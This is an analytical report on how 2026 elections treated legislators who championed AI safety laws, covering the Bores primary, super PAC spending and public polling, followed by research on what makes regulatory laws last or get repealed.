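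CNBC's October poll shows most clearly that opinions on AI development are separate from opinions on local data centres. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause. But 40% opposed a data centre within 10 miles of their home, and only 29% were in favour.

There is some evidence that the measures also reflected wider distrust. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same webinar as Buchanan, argued that broader anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centres. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called them "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. In Texas, where the tax break for data centres may cost the state $3.3 billion, people used the subject to talk about who gets public money. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across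 the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes a local organiser who said rural voters connected the subsidies with school closures.

A legislator can reasonably conclude from these results that opposing the AI industry over a local project is safe in either party's districts. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions. The results give much weaker support for concluding that the same voters would reward a legislator who wrote a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

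### What could turn opinion

Industry groups have a reasonable case that this support is shallow. Few people have had to give up anything for AI safety, and pollsters seldom ask whether they would. Companies argue that strict rules could slow development and help China overtake the United States. Slower development could also delay benefits people value, and CBS News found that Americans are optimistic about AI's scientific advances. Data centres can bring jobs, investment and tax revenue, and some towns want them.

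The China argument could appeal to many voters. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults called competing with China extremely or very important, and about half said the same about promoting innovation. Both ranked well below keeping AI under human control, but a visible Chinese breakthrough or a cyberattack using a superior Chinese model might change that order. A serious accident involving an American model would push opinion further toward human control.

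It would be harder to blame AI safety laws for lost jobs, because most Americans already expect AI itself to destroy jobs. That attack might still work in a district where an AI company employs many people or a large construction project depends on one.

Concern about prices currently hurts the industry. According to Reason, voters' main concern about data centres is that they will raise electricity bills, so a company that warned about the cost of regulation would be bringing up a subject on which people already distrust it. Reminding people of the technology's benefits in general terms doesn't seem to help much. When Buchanan's focus groups heard that data centres support GPS navigation and Netflix, some participants replied that those services were already working fine.

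Taking away something people use would be much riskier. If a company withdrew a popular AI assistant from a state and blamed the state's new law, users would notice the same day and know which law to complain about, much as drivers did with the ignition interlock. Champions can reduce this risk by writing rules that developers can follow without withdrawing products, but a company could still withdraw one in protest.

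Opinion about AI has moved quickly in both directions. Napolitan News Service (2026) has asked registered voters whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. In June 2023 they were almost evenly divided. By July 2025, "good" led by 20 points, and by March 2026 the lead had disappeared. Gallup likewise found that attitudes cooled in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults.

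Support for regulation could fall just as fast. Background checks for gun buyers did roughly 25 to 36 points worse in three state referendums than in surveys, and a fall of that size would take support in CNN's poll from 71% to below half. But the Rutgers question had already mentioned innovation as a reason for minimal regulation. Even if opponents won over everyone who chose neither side in that survey, strict regulation would still lead 59% to 41%.

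## How AI safety champions have fared at the polls

Most politicians who wrote or led a major AI safety bill have won the elections they entered afterwards. The main exception is Alex Bores of New York, who is also the only one the industry is known to have spent millions to defeat. These races are only weak evidence that voters don't mind AI safety laws and that industry money can defeat the politicians behind them, because several of the winners had easy contests and Bores lost to another supporter of his AI safety law.

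| Champion and bill | Race | AI groups' money | Result | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener, California's SB 1047 and SB 53 | US House, 2026 | Public First supported him | Won with about 55% | San Francisco already knew him well |
| Alex Bores, New York's RAISE Act | US House primary, 2026 | About $8 million against, $19 million for | Lost by 39% to 35% | The winner also backed AI safety rules |
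| Manny Rutinel, Colorado's AI Act | US House, 2026 | About $1.6 million for | Beat the incumbent | National swing to Democrats |
| Doug Fiefia, Utah transparency bill | State Senate primary, 2026 | State race, outside federal records | Won | Few voters follow such races |
| James Maroney, Connecticut AI bill | State Senate, 2024 | No large AI super PAC yet | Won re-election | Incumbent |
| Brianna Titone, Colorado's AI Act | State House, 2024 | No large AI super PAC yet | Won re-election | Incumbent |
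| Brando Benifei, EU AI Act | European Parliament, 2024 | No US super PACs | Won re-election | Voters mainly chose between parties |

The table leaves out the state elections that Wiener and Rutinel won in 2024, and Titone's later run for state treasurer.

Maroney's and Titone's re-elections in 2024 are weak evidence about whether championing AI regulation loses votes. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, dates the first big AI super PAC to August 2025, so neither candidate faced one. Maroney's bill had passed only one chamber, and Colorado's law was more than a year from taking effect. Voters know little about state legislators, so most people in either district had probably never heard of the bills.

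Other champions' elections are not a useful test of how voters respond to AI safety legislation. Term limits barred Robert Rodriguez, who led the effort to pass Colorado's law in the state Senate, from running again in 2026. Mary Edly-Allen, who led work on an AI safety bill in Illinois, won her current term in 2024 and doesn't face voters again until 2028. Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Senate. His Brooklyn seat was up for election in November 2026, when Democrats did so well nationally that even an easy win would be poor evidence of the law's effect on voters.

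Brando Benifei of Italy and Dragoș Tudorache of Romania led the European Parliament's negotiations on the EU AI Act. Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, three months before the next European election. Benifei won another term, while Tudorache did not stand. Italians vote for a party's list but can also name candidates on it, so Benifei needed some personal support. But the law is unlikely to have affected many Italians' choice of party, because nearly every mainstream group had supported it.

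### The New York primary

New York's 12th district covers the Upper East and Upper West Sides of Manhattan and is safely Democratic, so the June 2026 primary was the real contest to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler. With 94% of ballot scanners reporting, Micah Lasher had 39.0% and Bores 35.0%, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, came third with 10.8%.

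Lasher would have been a strong candidate in any year. He had worked for Nadler, who endorsed him, as did Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. A super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Bores had the support of Carolyn Maloney, whom Nadler had beaten in a 2022 primary after new maps merged their districts, Fortune (2026) reported. Endorsements from defeated members like Maloney usually help less than those from retiring members like Nadler.

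The candidates also agreed about AI. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them. He then pledged to pursue much the same regulation as Bores, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million to defeat Bores.

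Its advertisements mostly attacked Bores over his past job at Palantir, a data company that works for the federal immigration authorities, rather than over the RAISE Act. Fairshake had used the same approach against Katie Porter. If the attacks hurt Bores, he lost votes because the law had made him a target, even though those voters may have liked the law.

### The attacks and the rescue money

Bores lost by about 5,000 votes, according to The Information. That was four percentage points, so roughly 125,000 people voted. AI groups and the Bloomberg-backed super PAC together spent about $37 million, or about $300 per ballot. Only one House primary has ever been more expensive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

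In a race that close, attacks can decide the result even if they persuade very few voters for the money spent. If everyone they persuaded switched from Bores to Lasher, they needed to persuade only 2,500 people, or 2% of voters. That comes to more than $3,200 a vote, about 16 times the price that the study of television advertising implied for a Senate race.

But the attacks also brought Bores a great deal of help. Suppose that championing the law affected his share of the vote in three ways:

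price = a − s − v

- a is the number of points he lost to the attacks.
- s is the number of points he gained from the spending, donations and publicity that his role attracted.
- v is the number of points he gained from voters who liked the position, which would be negative if more of them disliked it.

If a was 6, s was 5 and v was 1, championing the law lost Bores no votes on net. If s was only 3, it lost him 2 points, about enough to decide the race if those voters went to Lasher. The result gives only Bores's final share, which isn't enough to tell which case is right.

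Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash nearly won him the seat. The attacks may have made Bores famous, but little-known candidates often poll in single digits months before a primary and rise as people start paying attention, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

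Calvin also noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat, and took this as a sign that the group knew it hadn't caused it. The group could equally have kept quiet because the winner had just promised to regulate its donors.

Polls from the campaign are weak evidence. In March, after the two sides had spent $2.55 million, Public First and Leading the Future each gave Transformer a poll suggesting that its own advertising was working. Public First's poll showed Bores in the lead and Leading the Future's did not, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Both groups could choose which polls to release, and both wanted to impress donors.

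The balance of money shifted further toward Bores in the final weeks. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed about $4.2 million against him and $5.5 million for him in early June. By the primary on 23 June, the amount against him had roughly doubled and the amount for him had more than tripled. His supporters therefore had plenty of money to answer the attacks, although late advertising may reach voters who have already decided.

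Whether championing the law hurt Bores at the polls depends on how he would have done had he not championed it. He would probably have faced no AI super PAC, but he would also have had far less outside support and much less press coverage, and Lasher would still have had Nadler's and Bloomberg's support. It isn't clear that Bores would have done better than 35%. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* also found it unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt his chances of winning.

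### Whether Anthropic's support became a liability

Lasher clearly thought Anthropic's involvement was worth attacking. Fortune (2026) reported that, almost at once in a televised debate on 4 June, he suggested Bores would be beholden to the technology companies supporting him and accused him of telling voters only half the story. The attack was clever because Bores was presenting himself as the candidate whom powerful AI companies feared.

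The connection with Anthropic was partly indirect. Public First has super PACs and an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million in one quarter to a super PAC that had spent heavily for Bores. Sledge reports that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that the money not go toward elections. But paying for a group's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns, and few voters would have followed the distinction anyway.

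Bores could do little about it because he did not control the super PAC's advertisements or budget. He could have asked it to stop, but Leading the Future might have continued alone.

Nobody has published a measurement of how many votes the connection lost him. Lasher's decision to attack him over it is some evidence that it hurt, since campaigns tend to test their messages. But Democrats whom Public First supported in November won their races, so its backing didn't generally make candidates lose. It was probably more harmful in New York because the spending was enormous, the press covered it closely, and primary voters could choose another candidate who had similar views on AI and no AI company behind him.

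Some campaigners have tried to support regulation without relying on an AI developer. In June 2026, two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC whose backers include union members and AI safety researchers, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). It also takes donations from employees of AI companies, so an opponent could still attack it as industry-funded. It had about $400,000 on hand that July but later spent more than that in a single House race.

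### What the race told other politicians

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send signals to other politicians. Leading the Future signaled that anyone who regulates AI without consulting the industry will become a target, while Public First signaled that such politicians can count on its support.

A state legislator could reasonably take both a warning and encouragement from the Bores race. Leading the Future carried out its threat, but the champion it targeted received more than twice as much in support. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group also raised $20 million in about ten days around the primary, which its organisers credited to a backlash against the attacks. If attacks bring the other side that much money, they are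 a costly way to deter legislators from championing regulation.

However, a less prominent champion can't be sure that donors will help. Bores became a national cause because he was the first target, and donors may be less generous to later ones. Kovacevich thought another battle like this one was unlikely. Bores also had to give up his state Assembly seat to run, so losing the primary left him without elected office.

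### San Francisco

Scott Wiener ran for the House seat that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, was leaving. In California, the top two primary candidates advance to the general election regardless of party, and in November Wiener faced a fellow Democrat, Connie Chan. Pelosi endorsed Chan, according to CBS News. Wiener led 55.5% to 44.5% when Chan conceded the day after the election (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*).

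The national swing to Democrats can't explain Wiener's win, because both candidates were Democrats. He also won in San Francisco, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, after writing laws to regulate the industry that dominates the city's economy. Most earlier champions of car, drug and tobacco safety came from places where the regulated industry employed few people.

Scott Wiener's support for AI regulation was less politically risky than it sounds, because the industry was divided. Anthropic endorsed his successful bill, SB 53, and many people who work on AI want it regulated, whereas coal miners have no such reason to vote for a senator who wants to close mines.

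Wiener also had the advantage of already representing almost everyone who could vote in the race. He had represented the whole city in the state Senate since 2016, and a California Senate district has nearly a million people, more than a congressional district. Bores was new to most of the voters he needed, because a New York Assembly district has only about a sixth as many people as a congressional district. Wiener was also famous for his work on housing, which probably influenced the votes of more San Franciscans, for and against him, than AI did.

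Wiener's easy win doesn't rule out the possibility that championing AI safety lost him votes. If it lowered his share by 5 points, he would have won 60.5% without it.

Leading the Future never mounted a campaign against him like the one against Bores. Treating the two races as an experiment would exaggerate the effect of the attacks, because a super PAC chooses its targets. It has good reason to attack a little-known candidate in a crowded primary, where it can expect better results, rather than a well-known one who is likely to win.

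### Utah and Colorado

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, sponsored a bill on AI transparency. Early in 2026, the White House pressed him to drop it as part of its campaign against state AI laws. He refused, criticised AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money while campaigning for the state Senate, and won the June primary. Axios quotes him as saying that he would keep working on AI in the Senate.

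This is the best evidence so far that a Republican can defy President Trump's administration on AI and survive a Republican primary. But it is only one state legislative primary, a kind of race in which few people vote, and many voters may not have known about the dispute. Pressure over a bill is also much milder than a presidential endorsement of an opponent, which has ended many Republican careers.

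Opposing AI development did not guarantee success in Utah either. On the same day, state legislator Karianne Lisonbee lost a congressional primary to Representative Blake Moore after making his position on a proposed data centre a central issue. Moore had not opposed the project, though he said local communities should have a say over its water use.

Manny Rutinel was one of the two main sponsors of Colorado's AI Act in the state House. In November 2026 he unseated Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman. White reports that the Public First network spent $600,000 against Evans, and that You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary.

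Rutinel's win is weak evidence about how voters respond to AI regulation because Evans would have struggled against almost any Democrat. Evans had won the seat by less than a point in 2024. If his share had fallen by 8 points, as the Republican share did nationally, he would have lost by about 15 points. Rutinel could then have lost a great many votes over the Colorado law and still won.

### Leading the Future's record

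Leading the Future had backed 26 candidates in primaries completed by July 2026, and 25 of them won, according to CNBC. Kovacevich pointed out that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win, so this record, like Fairshake's, is weak evidence that the group can change results.

The network's candidates lost all three competitive general elections it entered, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Its largest bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on her, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

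The result cannot show whether the $4.8 million won or lost Graham votes, or had no effect. The nickname suggests AI money can harm the candidate it is meant to help, at least where people are angry about data centres. But Andrews could have attacked Graham over data centres without the super PACs, and Democrats also won Senate seats that year in Texas, Iowa and Kansas.

The network did win one notable race. It supported Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, who beat a Republican backed by Public First.

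AI groups seem to have become less confident during the year that their spending would work. Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future had another reason to hold back, since it began with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left for the next campaign. Members of Congress who regulate AI can't assume that these groups will no longer spend against them.

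### Public First's record and the Democratic wave

Public First presented the election as a defeat for opponents of regulation, but the results for the candidates it supported closely followed party lines. Gage names four Democrats and five Republicans the network supported in the general election. All four Democrats won, but Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the only Republican who did.

The table also includes the candidates whom Gage and White list on the industry's side. Among them are four Republican senators and Senate candidates supported by Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that favours AI development. The table omits Wiener because his opponent was also a Democrat.

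| Candidates backed by | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Leading the Future or Alliance for a Better Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 7 |

A candidate's party predicted these results better than which side of the AI debate had supported the candidate. Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 15 of the 16 candidates, while guessing that Public First's candidates would win and the others would lose would have been right for 11. The 16 are not a random sample, because they come from the races that attracted attention.

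The national swing to the Democrats was very large. Hashim wrote the morning after the election that they might win as many as 261 of the 435 House seats. According to Jeyaretnam's *The Democratic Wins No Election Forecaster Expected* (2026), they won more than a dozen races that no election forecaster had expected them to win. ABC News' *Democrats projected to take Congress in blue wave* (2026) attributed the swing to discontent with Trump and the economy. National Journal's *The problem with analyzing a tsunami election* (2026) cautioned that the results don't necessarily show what voters want beyond a rejection of Trump and the Republicans.

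Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, had perfect records, which need the same caution. They spent against candidates they considered too friendly to the AI industry. Gage counts 11 targets and 11 defeats, but both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so only ten people lost. Nine of them were Republicans, in a terrible year for their party.

In the tenth case, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, lost his seat in a year that favored almost every other Democratic incumbent, so the Democratic wave can't explain his defeat. The group's money may have contributed, but voters in both parties were also unusually willing to drop incumbents in 2026, and one defeat isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

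Even organisations that would like to claim the election as a victory for AI regulation have been cautious about doing so. Hiscott and Hendrycks, writing for the Center for AI Safety, said it was unclear how strongly AI had affected congressional results.

### Why spending totals differ

Published totals for AI groups' spending vary widely. Some of the variation is due to timing, and some to what each organisation counts.

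| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Over $54 million | 17 groups, up to 12 June |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| $72.3 million | AI super PACs in federal races, up to 6 November |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate contests |

The first total comes from Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), which used a wide list of groups. This total is higher than Sledge's figure even though it stops before some of the primaries. Gage took the third total from Transformer's tracker, and Stan took the fourth from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that White runs.

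Anyone compiling a tracker has to decide which groups belong to the AI industry. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes selected committees with known ties to AI. This can be difficult because some donors have interests in several industries. Chris Larsen, for example, made his fortune in cryptocurrency, but his super PAC campaigned mainly on AI.

Estimates of the support for Bores differ mainly because they count different groups. NOTUS counted only Public First and put the total at roughly $13 million, while Rogelberg also included other groups that favoured regulation, such as Larsen's, and put it at $19 million. Comparing $8 million of attacks with $13 million of support therefore understates how much help Bores had.

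Trackers also differ in which kinds of spending they include. Most campaign advertisements openly call for a candidate's election or defeat, and groups must report these to the Federal Election Commission within 24 or 48 hours. White's newsletter, Citation Needed, explains that different rules apply to an advertisement that only mentions a candidate shortly before an election. Groups report donations only monthly or quarterly, so a group can appear to have spent more than it raised.

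Good-faith totals for AI money in the South Carolina race differ by as much as $1.6 million. Transformer's tracker recorded $3.2 million of support for Graham from Leading the Future's network, White counted nearly $4.1 million of AI money across the primary runoff and the general election, and press reports put the figure at $4.8 million.

All the trackers rely on federal records, so they miss a good deal of the money spent in state politics. In Florida's 2026 race for governor, Leading the Future funded a group supporting the Republican Byron Donalds, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Arizona Capitol Times reported that Public First, which is on the other side of the AI debate, had also run advertisements for Donalds. This is a serious gap for research on champions because most AI safety laws are state laws and most of the legislators who write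 them run for state office, where they could face a damaging industry campaign that no national tracker records.

Spending totals measure each side's effort, not how much it changed the results. By early November, groups that favoured stronger rules had spent $44.4 million on federal races and groups that favoured lighter ones had spent $27.9 million, according to Gage. The industry side had raised more for much of the year but saved a larger share. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill should probably worry more about the money Leading the Future has saved than what it has spent.

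### What seven races can show

Seven champions in the table faced voters, and six won. These wins disprove the strongest version of the threat, that writing an AI safety law ends a political career. Wiener wrote two major bills, one of which became law, and moved up to Congress. Fiefia defied his party's White House and won a primary.

They are not enough to measure the electoral price. Suppose that researchers had a good forecast of how each champion would have done without the bill, and that such forecasts typically miss by 4 points. The average error across seven races would then be:

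4 / √7 ≈ 1.5 points

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a penalty at the usual 5% significance threshold if the penalty is about 2.8 times that error, or a little over 4 points. Detecting a 2-point penalty would take about 31 champions, and more in practice, because primary results are harder to forecast and nobody has a reliable forecast for most of these races.

The seven are also unlikely to be typical of legislators who might sponsor an AI bill. Five were US Democrats, three of them running where Democrats nearly always win. No champion has yet defended a competitive state seat against a well-funded campaign about an AI law. These races also leave out any legislators who considered writing a bill but decided against it after seeing what happened to Bores.

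## What makes regulatory laws last or fall

A law's durability depends less on whether its champion wins elections than on which party holds power and who has organised to defend or attack the law. Durability means how long a law stays in force before somebody repeals, delays, weakens or stops enforcing it. A law can work for fifty years after a politician loses an election over it, and a politician can win an election after passing a law that never takes effect.

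### Ways to undo a law

Repeal attracts the most attention, but opponents who lack the votes for it have other methods.

| Method | What happens | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The legislature removes the law | Congress abolished the national speed limit in 1995 |
| Amendment | The legislature changes its terms | In 2018 Congress freed many mid-sized banks from the strictest Dodd-Frank rules |
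| Delay | The legislature or an agency moves the start date back | Congress twice postponed a tax on expensive health plans, then repealed it before anyone had paid |
| Preemption | A federal law overrides state laws | In 2016 Congress replaced Vermont's labels for genetically modified food with a weaker national rule |
| Expiry | The law reaches an end date written into it | The assault weapons ban lapsed in 2004 |
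| Defunding | Officials may not spend money on the law | From late 2011 Congress barred the Energy Department from enforcing its light bulb efficiency standards |
| Non-enforcement | Officials decline to apply the law | In 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law |

Courts can also strike down a law or part of one.

A law can stay on the books but lose much of its effect. Congress or the courts have repealed or cut back several of the most consequential provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care reform, some before they took effect (Scheffler 2024). The law now does far less than the version President Obama signed, but a count of repealed laws would not include it.

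Scheffler traces some of these losses to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that help a bill pass also make the law easier to undo later. The tax on expensive health plans is a plausible example. Congress passed it in 2010 but delayed it until 2018, which made it easier to vote for and gave employers and unions eight years to fight it. A delayed start protects legislators at the next election but can make the law less likely to last.

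By contrast, when Congress stopped the Energy Department from enforcing the light bulb standards, manufacturers had already retooled their factories and mostly complied anyway.

### How often laws fall

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic programmes created from 1971 onwards in "After Enactment: The Lives and Deaths of Federal Programs" (2010). They found that a programme was in more danger when the party that had created it lost seats in Congress. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies what happens to laws after they pass, told the Niskanen Center that in this study a programme had a 4% to 5% chance of dying or changing form in each of its first ten years. If that risk stayed constant, between 34% and 40% of programmes would die or change form within a decade:

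1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Outright repeal of a major law is much rarer. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) searched newspapers and reference works and found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. Repeals were most likely when the majority party agreed internally and had just returned to power after a long time in the minority, and each condition strengthened the effect of the other. In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), they estimated that when Republicans took over Congress in 1995, after decades of almost unbroken Democratic control, a one-standard-deviation increase in the party's unity roughly tripled the probability of repeal (a 208% increase). Greater unity had no effect for a majority that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade.

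Jordan Ragusa tracked the landmark laws that Congress passed between 1951 and 2006. According to LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), the risk of repeal rose for about ten years after a law passed and then declined. Divided government, in which neither party controls the presidency and both chambers, lowered the risk by 25%. The risk was 20% lower if the party that passed the law still held at least one chamber. If the two effects multiply, as models of this kind usually assume, together they lower the risk by 40% (0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60).

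These figures are easy to misread, because Ragusa counted a law as repealed if Congress removed even one of its provisions. He estimated a 52% chance that the health care law would lose at least one provision in the next Congress if Republicans won only the House. But he guessed that the law had 1,300 provisions. If each were equally and independently at risk, the chance of losing any particular one would be only about 1 in 1,800. Republicans did win the House, and in April 2011 Congress repealed a tax-reporting requirement that even some Democrats had wanted to drop. The rest of the law was barely affected.

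The decline in risk after ten years is also ambiguous. It might mean that laws become harder to remove as people adapt to them, but it would also appear if weak laws fell first. Suppose that half of all new laws have a 10% chance of falling each year and half have a 1% chance, and that these chances never change. The overall rate starts at 5.5% a year, then drops to about 3.5% after ten years and 2.2% after twenty, because most of the surviving laws are the strong ones. Under either explanation, a champion whose law has lasted ten years can be more confident that it will survive, but protecting a weak law for that long may not make it any safer.

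Amendment seems to follow a different pattern from repeal. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress was more likely to amend significant laws if they had passed under divided government or when the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. They argue that a strong, united coalition can write its preferences into a law and protect them. Ragusa found that laws passed under divided government were less likely to be repealed, at least over long periods.

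Both findings can be true because a compromise between rivals tends to leave gaps and awkward provisions that later legislators want to fix, but neither party gains much by repealing a law it helped to pass. A champion who recruits supporters from the other party should therefore expect more amendments, some of which may strengthen the law, and a lower risk of repeal.

### What close votes reveal

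Comparing laws that passed with bills that failed would exaggerate the effect of passing, because popular measures are more likely to pass and would also have been more likely to become law later if they had failed at first. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff dealt with this problem in "Persistence in Policy: Evidence from Close Votes" by studying close referendums on more than 800 state policies since 1900.

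A measure that wins 50.5% of the vote is hardly more popular than one that wins 49.5%. Bad weather or a misleading advertisement could have reversed either result. Narrow winners and narrow losers should therefore be alike on average in everything except whether they passed, and any later difference between them is an effect of passing. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The effect at any later date is:

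effect = W − L

- W is the percentage of narrow winners that are in force at that date.
- L is the percentage of narrow losers that are in force because someone adopted them later.

Right after a close vote, all of the winning measures were in force and none of the losing ones were, a difference of 100 percentage points. A century later, just under 80% of the narrow winners and just under 40% of the narrow losers were in force, so about 40 points of that difference remained. Repeal and other reversals of winning measures account for only about 20 of the 60 points that disappeared. The other 40 come from losing measures that eventually passed, mostly within a few decades. Winning a vote thus matters for a very long time, and when it stops mattering, it is usually because the policy would have passed anyway.

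Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted to a similar degree across subjects, whether the measures were important or trivial. The best explanation was that people stop paying attention. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and afterwards few people care enough to change the result, even if most voters would now prefer something else. There was little evidence that living under a policy made people like it more. Measures that had received more news coverage before the vote persisted less, so a law may be less likely to last if its opponents have drawn attention to it.

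The method is limited because it counts a law as in force even if no one enforces it, and because most of the data come from referendums, although smaller samples of ordinary legislation showed a similar pattern. In Congress, proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form, so a single victory may matter less where legislators can bargain over the details. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, applied the same design to land preservation votes and found that advocates often reverse a narrow defeat later.

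Only about a fifth of referendum measures disappeared in a century, whereas on the figures above, a third or more of federal programmes die or change form in a decade. The definitions differ, and merging one programme into another counts as a change. But a programme needs money from Congress every year, while a rule stays on the statute book until somebody acts. Opponents of a law that depends on annual funding therefore get a chance to weaken it every year.

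### Who has adapted to the law and who still resents it

Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* gives several reasons why repealing a law is harder than passing a new one. Legislators who write a new bill can adjust it and trade favours until they have a majority, while those proposing a repeal can offer little more than a return to the old situation. The party that passed the law defends it because it is part of the party's reputation. People who benefit from the law also fight to keep it. Ragusa and Birkhead classified 60 years of bills into five kinds, and repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber.

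The argument about beneficiaries works best for pensions and subsidies. Repealing a safety regulation would usually give a few firms a large gain and harm no organised group. Safety laws therefore need some other protection from repeal.

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik studied American reforms that served the general public at the expense of well-organised interests. He argued that such reforms last when they change the politics around them. Firms make investments that are worthwhile only under the new rules, new groups form that would lose from a reversal, and the old coalition of opponents breaks up. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, new carriers entered the market and old ones rebuilt their networks around hub airports. By the time the losers might have wanted the old system back, the industry was no longer organised as it had been under regulation. By contrast, the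 Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks, but the lobbyists remained active and later Congresses gradually granted new breaks.

A hypothetical example shows the role of investment. Suppose a safety rule will cost a company $100 million, including $80 million to redesign its products before the rule takes effect. A campaign to overturn the rule would cost $30 million and would certainly succeed.

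| When the company campaigns | Saved by repeal | Cost of the campaign | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the redesign | $100 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| After the redesign | $20 million | $30 million | −$10 million |

Once a company has paid for a redesign that a rule requires, it would rather keep the rule. Repeal might even hurt the company by letting in cheaper competitors that never redesigned anything. A rule that mostly requires staff time has much less of this protection from repeal, because companies would save those wages every year if it were gone.

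Patashnik's *Countermobilization* (2023) examines laws that create their own opponents. The standard example of a rapid backlash is the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which expanded health insurance for older Americans and made the better-off among them pay for it, although many already had similar cover. They organised against the charge, and Congress repealed most of the law within eighteen months.

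Patashnik and Zelizer warned in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that scholars had given too little attention to how fragile inherited policies can be. Their cases were the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms. Congress's 2018 amendment of Dodd-Frank supports their warning. It raised the size at which a bank automatically faces the toughest supervision from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion. Mid-sized banks had been paying for supervision every year, so they still had a reason to lobby.

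Beneficiaries don't always save a young law. Ragusa gave the clean energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 a good chance of surviving the Congress that began in 2025, partly because many of the companies receiving them were in Republican districts. Eighteen House Republicans had signed a letter asking their leaders not to repeal the tax credits too soon. But in July 2025, Congress ended the credit for electric cars and set early end dates for the wind and solar credits. It kept the subsidies for computer chip factories, which Ragusa had also given a good chance of surviving, and made one of them more generous. Three years may have been too short for the clean energy companies to become powerful, or the Republican Party may have cared more about this issue than about the companies' money.

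### Motorcycle helmets and car standards

In September 1966 President Johnson signed two road safety laws on the same day. One was the car safety law that Ribicoff, Magnuson and Nelson had championed. The other, the Highway Safety Act, led the federal government to press states to require motorcycle helmets. The car standards survived, while most of the helmet laws fell within about fifteen years.

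Federal officials applied the car standards directly to a small number of manufacturers, but they relied on state legislatures to pass helmet laws. States that refused could lose part of their federal highway money. The threat worked, and by 1975 all but three states required every rider to wear a helmet. But many of these legislatures had acted for the money, so the laws depended on a federal penalty that Congress could remove.

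The costs also differed. Manufacturers redesigned their cars and spread the expense over millions of sales. After that, returning to the old designs would have saved them little, and every competitor had to meet the same standards. Motorcyclists had to buy helmets too, but the price was never their main complaint. Riders who disliked wearing a helmet disliked it on every trip, and having already paid for one didn't change that.

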